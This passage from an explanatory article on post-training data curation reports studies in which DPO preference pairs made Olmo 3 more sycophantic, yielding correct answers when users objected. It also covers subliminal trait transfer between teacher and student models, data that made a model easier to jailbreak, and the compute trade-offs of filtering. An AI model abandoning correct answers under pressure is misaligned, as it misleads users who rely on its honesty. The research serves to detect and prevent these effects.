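Nearly half of the DPO data were delta learning pairs, with answers from Qwen 3 32B chosen over answers from Qwen 3 0.6B. Training on these pairs alone had a larger effect than training on the full dataset, though the paper gives the rate for this run as 35% in its text and 38.1% in its table. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels cut the rate to 0.6%, which shows that the direction of the contrast matters. The swap isn't a usable remedy, because it also cut accuracy on the full MMLU from 57.7% to 39.3%, partly because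 many answers became too long-winded to give a letter in time.

The pairs contained no examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of the dataset was conversations with several turns. A search found 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and the model did not abandon a right answer in any of them. A model judge rated 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's stated view. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time. Considered individually, the pairs favoured correcting users slightly more often than flattering them.

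Filtering also failed to reduce sycophancy when Blank and colleagues used Goodfire's method to remove up to 60,000 pairs. They then tried logit-linear selection, which scores a pair by how much a system prompt describing a trait raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring delta learning pairs made a model at most three points more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random ones, and no more sycophantic under Olmo 3's own training settings.

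The results for random subsets help to explain why. DPO on 10,000 delta learning pairs gave a rate of 14.3%, 50,000 gave 27.3% and 75,000 gave 31.1%. The largest cut still left at least 65,000 of the 125,000 pairs, enough to produce nearly the whole effect if the signal is spread evenly across them.

The trait prompt was hard to write. Telling the SFT model that it was "extremely sycophantic" raised its sycophancy rate by only 0.8 points, while telling it to yield to social pressure raised the rate by 16 points. A filter based on a general description of sycophancy could therefore miss examples of yielding to social pressure.

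### How well the teachers predict the student

Blank and colleagues ran DPO with different pairs of teacher models, always from the same family, and compared the student's sycophancy rate with ln(s_C/s_R). Here s_C is the rate of the teacher that wrote the chosen answers, and s_R is the rate of the one that wrote the rejected answers. The student's rate and this log-ratio were strongly related, with an R² of 0.76. Here are six of the pairings:

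| Chosen teacher | Rejected teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen 3 0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 22.2% |
| Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen 3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen 3 4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen 3 14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

The Olmo 2 pairings support the theory. The smaller Olmo 2 model is more sycophantic, and the student became more sycophantic when that model wrote the chosen answers. The last two pairings go against the theory. Qwen 3 4B is slightly more sycophantic than the 14B model, but the student's sycophancy rate doubled when the 14B model wrote the chosen answers and halved when the 4B model did.

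The correlation also depends heavily on Qwen 3 0.6B, which almost never changed its answer unless the user named a different one. Without the six pairings that include this model, the R² calculated from the published rates drops to about 0.18. Some drop is expected because the remaining ratios cover a much narrower range. Still, the student may be learning a more general difference between strong and weak models, of which sycophancy is only one part.

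Even Qwen 3 0.6B's low rate of giving in depends on the test. When the user named a wrong answer, it gave in 59% of the time, compared with 54% for Qwen 3 32B. The smaller model may seem firm mostly because it tends to repeat itself.

### Why a contrast can carry a trait

Suppose a turn of phrase appears in 51% of chosen answers and 49% of rejected ones. No reader would notice this in a single pair, but over 125,000 pairs the phrase appears about 2,500 more times on the chosen side, ten times the variation expected by chance. DPO adds up the effect of every pair, so it can learn the difference reliably. A curator could balance the phrase by removing just 2,500 pairs, but would first have to identify it, and there may be thousands of such small differences.

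Because DPO learns from the ratio between the two teachers, the student of Qwen 3 32B could end up almost three times as sycophantic as its chosen teacher. Six other training methods that contrast good answers with bad ones raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO. Further SFT on the chosen answers alone produced a little under half of DPO's increase, so imitating those answers may explain part of the rise.

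The theory doesn't fully explain this, because the DPO formula describes how the model should answer prompts like those in the data, and almost none of those prompts included a user's objection. The student must have associated ordinary differences in writing with a way of handling pressure, perhaps because the two occur together in text it had already seen. Blank and colleagues don't identify which features carry the trait.

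### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and others described a stranger case, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual experiment:

1. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
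4. A copy of the original model trains on about 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the system prompt.
5. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often says cats.

Cloud and others attributed this to teacher and student starting with the same weights. In that case, a training step that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also tends to move its weights towards the teacher's, so the student picks up the preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises later findings that most of the transfer depends on the few tokens where teachers with different traits would make different predictions, and that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a vector added to its activations, which the student learns to reproduce.

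Researchers disagree about whether the effect requires teacher and student to share their initial weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it does. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer without shared initial weights in small models of 160 million parameters. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control student, with a median gain of 35 points. With different initial weights and a different order of training data, 19% did, and their median gain was 0.8 points. A shared origin therefore seems very important but not strictly necessary.

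Nief and colleagues found that the transfer disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small set of added weights. It also usually disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, so doing that doesn't prevent it in every model.

Subliminal learning and the sycophancy result both involve a signal too faint to see in any one example. In the usual subliminal experiment, a student imitates one teacher on data unrelated to the trait, and transfer is strongest between copies of the same model. In Olmo 3, the data was ordinary conversation, the signal was a difference between two teachers, and both teachers came from another developer's model family. The signal therefore probably depended on something that different models process in similar ways, such as style, rather than on a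 quirk of shared weights.

### Choosing the teachers and testing the student

Since no filter worked, Blank and colleagues recommend taking chosen and rejected answers from models with similar levels of sycophancy. Developers can approximate this by having a judge pick from the answers of a large pool of models. Their results for Tülu 3 8B support using a pool. Training on its original DPO data, which came from a pool, lowered its sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%, while training on delta learning answers to the same prompts raised it to 27.0%. A pool doesn't always prevent an increase, though, as the pairs picked by GPT-4.1 still raised Olmo 3's rate from 12.5% to 21.1%.

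Choosing teachers with similar measured rates isn't enough either. The rates for Qwen 3 14B and 4B differ by less than two points, yet one ordering of the two doubled the student's rate. Testing teachers can rule out some bad choices, but a developer also needs to train a small student on the data and test it. Testing the model after each training stage shows where a behaviour came from. Blank and colleagues could trace the behaviour to DPO only because Ai2 had released the model from every stage. Before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy.

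Developers can also examine a dataset as a whole. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for the system prompt that would make a model most likely to produce the data. They first train a prompt made of raw numbers, then have the model put it into words, keeping the sentences that best predict the data. On number sequences from teacher models that favoured a particular animal, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. The method also recovered traits from real preference pairs, but Hu and colleagues had selected those pairs to carry a trait, which makes the task easier than finding an unknown trait in a normal dataset.

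Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, look for concepts that separate chosen answers from rejected ones before training begins. Using this method, they found that Olmo 3's DPO data made the model easier to jailbreak, that is, to trick into harmful answers. They then compared remedies by planting traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the prompts. For broad traits, removing the tokens that expressed the trait was less reliable than three methods that keep the data. One subtracts a score for the trait from the reward. Another shifts the model's activations towards the trait during training, so that the model has less need to learn the trait. The third instructs the model to show the trait during training and drops the instruction afterwards. All three require the developer to know which trait to target.

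It isn't clear how far the sycophancy findings extend to current models. The student models all had 7 or 8 billion parameters and came from two families. The test covered only multiple-choice factual questions, and the model had to reply to each objection with a single letter, so it couldn't explain why its first answer was right. The results may not predict whether a model will defend a correct answer in normal conversation, or whether it will flatter a user about something like a business plan.

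## What curation gains for what it costs

Training a small student on each candidate dataset can reveal problems that inspecting the examples misses, but it uses compute that could go into training the final model. Every filter that runs a model over the data also uses compute this way. A filter is worth paying for only if spending the same money elsewhere would improve the final model less.

### The arithmetic of filtering

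A model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations to process one token and about 6P to train on it. A more exact count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) was 12% to 20% above 6P for the Llama 2 models, so the approximation is good enough for comparing options.

Scoring data with a model the same size as the student takes a third as much compute as one training pass over that data. If the student has 8 billion parameters and the judge has 70 billion, scoring a token takes 140 billion operations and training on it takes 48 billion, so scoring the whole pool takes as much compute as 2.9 training passes over it.

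Suppose a developer scores a whole pool with a scorer of Q parameters, keeps a share a of it, and trains a student of S parameters for E passes. For each token in the pool, this costs 2Q + 6SEa operations, compared with 6SE for training on everything. Filtering saves computation only if

1 − a > Q / (3SE)

where 1 − a is the share dropped. If the developer reuses the scores in n training runs, the right-hand side shrinks by a factor of n. For an 8-billion-parameter student, these are the shares that the filter has to drop to break even:

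| Scorer | One pass | Three passes | Three passes, scores reused in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 4% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 8 billion | 33% | 11% | 2% |
| 70 billion | impossible | 97% | 19% |

Removing as much data as Meta did for Llama 4 can save enough training compute to run a large scoring model. Even if the student makes only one pass over the data, dropping half of it saves enough compute to score the full dataset with a model 1.5 times the student's size, and dropping 95% saves enough for a model 2.85 times its size.

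Many recent judges are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count towards the compute. ZTE filtered the SFT data for *NebulaExp-8B* with a Qwen3 model that has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion per token. Running it once over a pool takes about 0.9 times the compute of training an 8-billion-parameter student on that pool for one epoch.

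In practice, judge models use more compute than this, because they process grading instructions with every example and may also generate explanations. Generating a token takes more GPU time than reading one, because the model generates tokens one at a time.

### Labels, sampled answers and evaluation

Human labels cost far more than automatic scores. At the $1.30 per comparison that Banerjee and colleagues estimated, 100,000 comparisons would cost $130,000. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), scoring a pool of 4.8 million examples took 87 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost $261, about as much as 200 human comparisons.

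Sampling answers to measure difficulty also takes a lot of compute. ZTE graded the difficulty of its SFT examples partly by having the base model answer each question four times. For a model with P parameters, writing four answers takes about 8P operations per token of answer length, a third more than training once on a single answer of that length. Sampling adds less compute in RL, because training already needs a group of answers to every prompt.

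Evaluation took between 10% and 20% of the compute budget in Olmo 3's development. Even that much evaluation may not show whether a filter works, because scores vary between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, then built five more datasets to try to raise their accuracy. When they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than any of the differences they had been trying to explain. A subset of 15,607 examples, chosen for the structure of their reasoning, did no better than a random subset of the same size.

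To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

n = 2 · (3.24 · σ / Δ)²

training runs of each version, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With the Greek models' σ of 4.4 points, an effect of 6.3 points would take 11 runs per version, and one of 3.2 points would take 40. Kirouane and Petrocheilos couldn't afford either. Their σ is a rough estimate, since it comes from three runs, one of which went badly wrong.

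### Selection on a fixed compute budget

Yin and Rush trained more than 600 models to find which selection method works best when scoring and training share one budget. Their pool contained about 270,000 examples, or 95.7 million tokens. They selected subsets of 2.5% to 50% of the tokens for each of three benchmarks, and trained Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters for one pass.

From their figures, the cost of scoring the pool compares with one pass of training a 7-billion-parameter model on all of it as follows:

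| Selection method | Cost of scoring |
|---|---|
| Word overlap with examples of the target task (BM25) | almost nothing |
| Similarity according to a small embedding model | 1% |
| Perplexity, or how badly a 7-billion-parameter model predicts the text | 34% |
| LESS, the gradient-based influence estimate | 184% |

For a given number of training examples, LESS produced the best models, but it used more compute than training on the whole pool. For students with 7 or 13 billion parameters, word overlap and the small embedding model gave better results for the compute they used. When a 7-billion-parameter model scored the data for a 70-billion-parameter student, perplexity and LESS became worthwhile once the training set exceeded 5% of the pool.

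Yin and Rush summarised their results with a curve of diminishing returns:

score = s₀ + (s_max − s₀) · (1 − exp(−λ · C / C_full))

Here s₀ is the untrained model's score, s_max is the ceiling, C is the total compute used for scoring and training, C_full is the compute needed to train on all the data, and λ measures how quickly performance improves with compute for a given method. Extending the curves from the two smaller students suggests that perplexity scoring becomes worthwhile when the student is about five times the scorer's size, and LESS when it is about ten times. The runs with 70 billion parameters are consistent with the estimate for LESS, but no student was close enough to 35 billion to test the estimate for perplexity scoring. Because C includes the compute used for scoring, the curve makes a compute-heavy method appear to improve the model before any training has taken place.

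Reusing the scores helps, but LESS needs many uses to make up for its extra compute. On MMLU with the 7-billion-parameter student, LESS overtook the methods that use less compute only when 20 target tasks shared the gradient computation. With the 13-billion-parameter student, it needed ten target tasks.

Two choices in the study favour the methods that need little compute. The student models trained for only one pass, whereas with three passes scoring would take a third as much compute relative to training. The theory also gives every method the same maximum performance, so selection can save compute but can never produce a better model than the full pool does. In some later experiments, models trained on a subset outperformed those trained on the full pool.

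### Random selection from large pools

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind LESS, tested six selection methods in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*. They used two pools closer in size to those developers use. OpenHermes 2.5 has over a million examples from 16 sources, and the WildChat pool has about 440,000 English conversations. Each method selected 10,000 examples, and the team also made five random selections of the same size. The scores are averages over standard benchmarks.

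| Model and pool | Five random selections | Worst method | Best method | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, OpenHermes | 57.0–59.3 | 54.0 | 59.6 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, OpenHermes | 51.6–54.0 | 47.6 | 53.5 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2 7B, WildChat | 58.5–59.6 | 53.8 | 60.5 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, WildChat | 52.8–54.4 | 51.2 | 54.6 | 54.6 |

In three of the four settings, the best method beat the best random selection, but always by less than a point. A developer wouldn't know in advance which method would perform best. The best methods, DiverseEvol on OpenHermes and ZIP on WildChat, both select for variety, while the worst method in each setting scored examples one at a time. DiverseEvol took five to seven days on eight GPUs. ZIP needed no GPU but took about a week to select 50,000 examples.

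Xia and colleagues found no method significantly better than random selection, but their test could hardly have detected a difference. It pooled scores from separate benchmarks, which ranged from about 30 to over 80, and a one-point gain is small compared with that spread. The five random selections are much better evidence.

A simpler rule was to group the examples into clusters and favour long examples from each. With Llama 3, this scored 56.2 on data selected from OpenHermes and 55.5 on data from WildChat, higher than any of the random selections. It made no clear difference with Qwen2.

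Ivison and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about selection, using pools of 5.8 million and 4.8 million examples. Their best method, RDS+, looks for examples that resemble the target tasks:

1. Run a language model over each example and average its internal activations across the tokens, giving later tokens more weight.
2. Do the same for some sample questions and answers from each target task.
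3. Go through the samples in turn, each time taking the most similar example that is still in the pool.

They first selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks and trained a separate Llama 2 7B model on each set. The table gives the average scores for selecting from all 5.8 million examples and from a random 200,000 of them.

| Method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
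| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Medium perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| NV-Embed, a large embedding model | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| GTR, a small embedding model | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| LESS | 44.2 | too expensive |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

The lead of RDS+ over balanced random selection rose from 4.2 to 9.4 points as the pool grew. In a second test, a single model was trained on 326,000 examples and tested on all seven tasks. RDS+ scored 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection and 49.5 for the human-curated Tülu 2 mix. With Llama 3.1 8B and 939,000 examples from the other pool, RDS+ led random selection by 1.4 points.

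Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from the targets they used for selection. Xia and colleagues wanted a general model, so they used 1,000 random examples from the pool as the target for LESS. With that target, LESS selects for typical data, which random selection already provides. For RDS+, Ivison and colleagues used samples from the benchmarks they later tested on, or from closely matching data. This is reasonable when a developer knows what the model is for, but it gives RDS+ information that random selection doesn't have.

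When Ivison and colleagues instead used Arena Hard, a separate set of difficult user requests, as the target, the score on the first pool was still 50.4. On the second pool it was 67.3, more than seven points below random selection, so selecting for a general idea of good questions can make results much worse.

They also estimated total computation and found that RDS+ uses it more efficiently than random selection once about 326,000 examples are selected. Their formula seems to count two passes over the pool, although computing the activations takes only one, so the true threshold is probably lower. Even by their count, selecting 326,000 examples and training on them takes about 39% of the computation needed to train on the whole pool, and the resulting models score within 0.1 points of each other. Training on over a million selected examples gave a better model than training on all 5.8 million.

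### Why gains shrink and baselines mislead

Selecting 10,000 examples from 200,000 takes the top 5%, while selecting them from 5.8 million takes the top 0.2%. If a score were equal parts true quality and random error, both normally distributed, the larger pool would raise the average true quality of the selected examples from 1.5 to 2.3 standard deviations above the pool's average. Random error therefore can't explain why several methods got worse with the larger pool. A more likely cause is a bias that is mild across most of the pool but dominates the scores at the very top.

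On OpenHermes, the instructions IFD selected averaged only 42 tokens. A preference for short instructions can do little harm in a small pool from a single source, where the examples are fairly similar, but in a large mixed pool it can fill the entire selection with one kind of example. Choosing the highest-scoring examples within each cluster limits this problem. With one of the weakest methods, which ranks examples by the model's loss, it raised Llama 3's score from 47.6 to 52.5, still below the 53.0 average of random selections.

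The choice of random baseline can matter as much as the choice of method. One source, Open Orca, makes up 71% of the 5.8 million examples. In the test with 326,000 examples, plain random selection scored 44.5, while random selection drawing equally from every source scored 47.5. RDS+ leads the first baseline by 6.4 points and the second by 3.4, so a paper that reported only the first comparison would make the gain look nearly twice as large.

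A single random selection can also score low by chance. When Xia and colleagues trained Llama 3 on five random selections from OpenHermes, the best and worst scores differed by 2.4 points, and the standard deviation was about 0.9. With that much variation, reliably detecting a one-point gain would take about 17 training runs for each method.

Some methods also get more attempts than the baseline. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a search that uses 15 full evaluations to find a good recipe for selecting data. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, three separate searches scored 42.2, 42.3 and 41.7, compared with 40.5 for the best competing method. But a developer could also make 15 random selections of data and keep the best. If scores varied as much as they did on OpenHermes, this alone would add about 1.5 points on the benchmarks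 used to choose that selection.

A comparison can be unfair even when every method uses the same training settings. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* reports using the same fine-tuning settings for every method, which stops the developers from tuning only their own, but a subset of short answers and a subset of long ones may need different learning rates or numbers of passes. Random selection should also get the compute that the other method spends on scoring. Running a scorer of the student's size over 5.8 million examples takes as much compute as training the student on nearly a million examples for two passes, so a random set of only 10,000 is a weak baseline.

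### Tests from 2026

Recent tests mostly confirm that random selection is hard to beat. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compares five difficulty scores with random selection on datasets that include two collections of common-sense questions. Random selection was always competitive and often the best, and most performance curves had levelled off by the time training used half of the data. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* reports that random subsets often matched or beat popular methods. It also notes that many studies omit the model's score before fine-tuning. In some of its own tests, even the strongest methods did not improve on that score.

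*H-MSAE* (2026), by contrast, reports gains from curation. Its method selects 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in the Tülu 3 mix, weighing quality against coverage of different concepts. At three model sizes, models trained on this subset beat those trained on a random selection or the full mix, even though the mix was already curated. The method's advantage over other selection methods was clearer in subjective evaluations than on objective benchmarks, so part of it may reflect the style that graders prefer.

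More careful methods seem to help most when the selection is very small. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes selecting about 1,350 examples from 270,000. Word overlap and simple similarity measures did about as well as random selection, and trailed a method that uses gradients and favors varied examples by 1.3 to 2.6 points. In a selection this small, every redundant example takes the place of a useful one. Yin and Rush's preference for methods that need little compute may therefore not hold at this size, unless computing gradients would take more compute than is available.

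Most of these studies measure the model straight after SFT, which can be misleading if RL comes next. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compares data selections after both stages, with one pass of SFT and 64 steps of RL in every case. It reports that selecting varied reasoning traces improves generalisation after RL. Measuring after both stages is a better test for developers who plan to use RL, but it adds a training stage to every comparison.

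### Other uses for the compute

The simplest alternative to filtering is to train on more data. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, the full pools beat the average random selection of 10,000 examples by 1.2 to 4.2 points, but they were 44 to 100 times as large. A developer who has enough compute to train on that much data may gain more from it than from any of the six selection methods. This has limits, since training on about a million examples chosen with RDS+ worked better than training on the full 5.8 million.

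Using compute to write better answers may help more than using it to score existing ones better. Luo and colleagues rate selection as needing the least compute, rewriting more, and generating new data the most. That order can change with the models involved. For an 8-billion-parameter student, grading answers with a dense 70-billion-parameter judge takes as much compute as 2.9 training passes, while writing new ones with a model that uses 22 billion parameters per token takes as much as 0.9. The real gap is smaller because writing uses GPUs less efficiently than grading.

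ZTE rewrote its answers with two large Qwen models, then filtered them and graded their difficulty. Its SFT model for general instructions averaged 60.99, compared with 55.01 for Qwen's own version of the model with reasoning switched off. RL then added 0.86 points. The first gain can't be credited to filtering alone, since the two models differ in far more than filtering. But based on its ablations, ZTE ranked filtering for correctness as the most important factor.

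On-policy distillation gave larger gains than RL in some of ZTE's tests. The student model generates its own answers and a stronger teacher model assigns a probability to each token, so the student gets feedback on every token without a verifier. With 4,000 instruction-following prompts, this method beat RL on IFEval by up to 3.26 points and raised the general average by up to 4.43. Combining four specialist teachers used 10,000 prompts and raised the average by 4.18 points. These prompt counts exclude the training of the teachers, so the method best suits developers who already have them.

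### Unfiltered data in pre-training

A result from May 2026 suggests that filtering could become unnecessary in pre-training. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto made five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens of web text from Common Crawl. They trained models of increasing size on the original sample and each filtered version, for more and more passes. Small models did better on filtered text. But models with 330 million parameters or more, if trained for long enough, reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version.

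The training needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rose quickly with the size of the sample. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extend this trend to 240 trillion tokens and predict that unfiltered text would outperform text filtered with RefinedWeb, a standard set of filters, at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate of the largest current training runs.

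Even adding web pages with shuffled words eventually lowered the loss of large models, probably because related words still appeared on the same page. A large enough model can apparently distinguish junk from normal text and learn from both.

The same result is less likely with post-training data. A model can learn to treat a page of scrambled words as a separate kind of text because it looks nothing like a good answer. But a confident wrong answer to an ordinary question resembles a right one, and SFT trains the model to give it when someone asks. Mohri and colleagues make a similar distinction, and expect that a model would learn the wrong capital of France if trained on enough sentences naming Copenhagen. They found that web pages supported the answers to exam questions at least ten times as often as they contradicted them. A post-training set with wrong answers, reversed preference labels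 or faulty answer keys doesn't have that protection.

Pre-training teaches a model to predict all kinds of text, so learning to predict bad writing does little harm, whereas post-training narrows the model to the answers its developers want. Post-training also uses far less data and makes only a few passes over it, and filtering helped under those conditions in the pre-training experiments.

### When curation pays

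Curation helps most when the pool is noisy. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, one method beat training on all of a noisy pool with Llama 3, and the same method beat it by 3.3 points with Qwen2.5. If a pool is already clean and varied, a random subset will contain most of what a selected one does.

A small training budget also makes selection more valuable, but it makes the compute used for scoring harder to justify. A developer who wants 10,000 examples from a pool of millions will use far more compute on scoring than on training, unless the scorer is small or several projects share the scores. For methods based on similarity, a small scorer may be good enough. Ivison and colleagues used RDS+ with different scorers to select data for eight models. The trained models averaged 61.9 with a scorer of 1.5 billion parameters and 62.4 to 62.5 with scorers of 70 billion. Methods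 that measure how the student responds to training may be less flexible about the scorer. Sun and colleagues got worse selections when they replaced the original student with a copy that had already trained on 5% of the data.

In RL, filtering by pass rate saves the most when generating each answer takes a lot of compute or many tool calls. A group of 16 web-search answers that all earn the same reward can waste up to 1,600 tool calls, but the saving may be negligible for short maths answers.

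All of this depends on a reliable checker. Suppose a checker catches 90% of bad examples but also rejects 10% of good ones. About a fifth of the examples it removes are good if 30% of the pool is bad, but nearly four fifths are good if only 3% of the pool is bad. Tests and answer keys can keep these errors rare at little cost, and a trained verifier like Dockerless can help when running the tests is impractical. With a less reliable checker and a fairly clean pool, a developer is often better off keeping the data and spending the money on more training or better answers.
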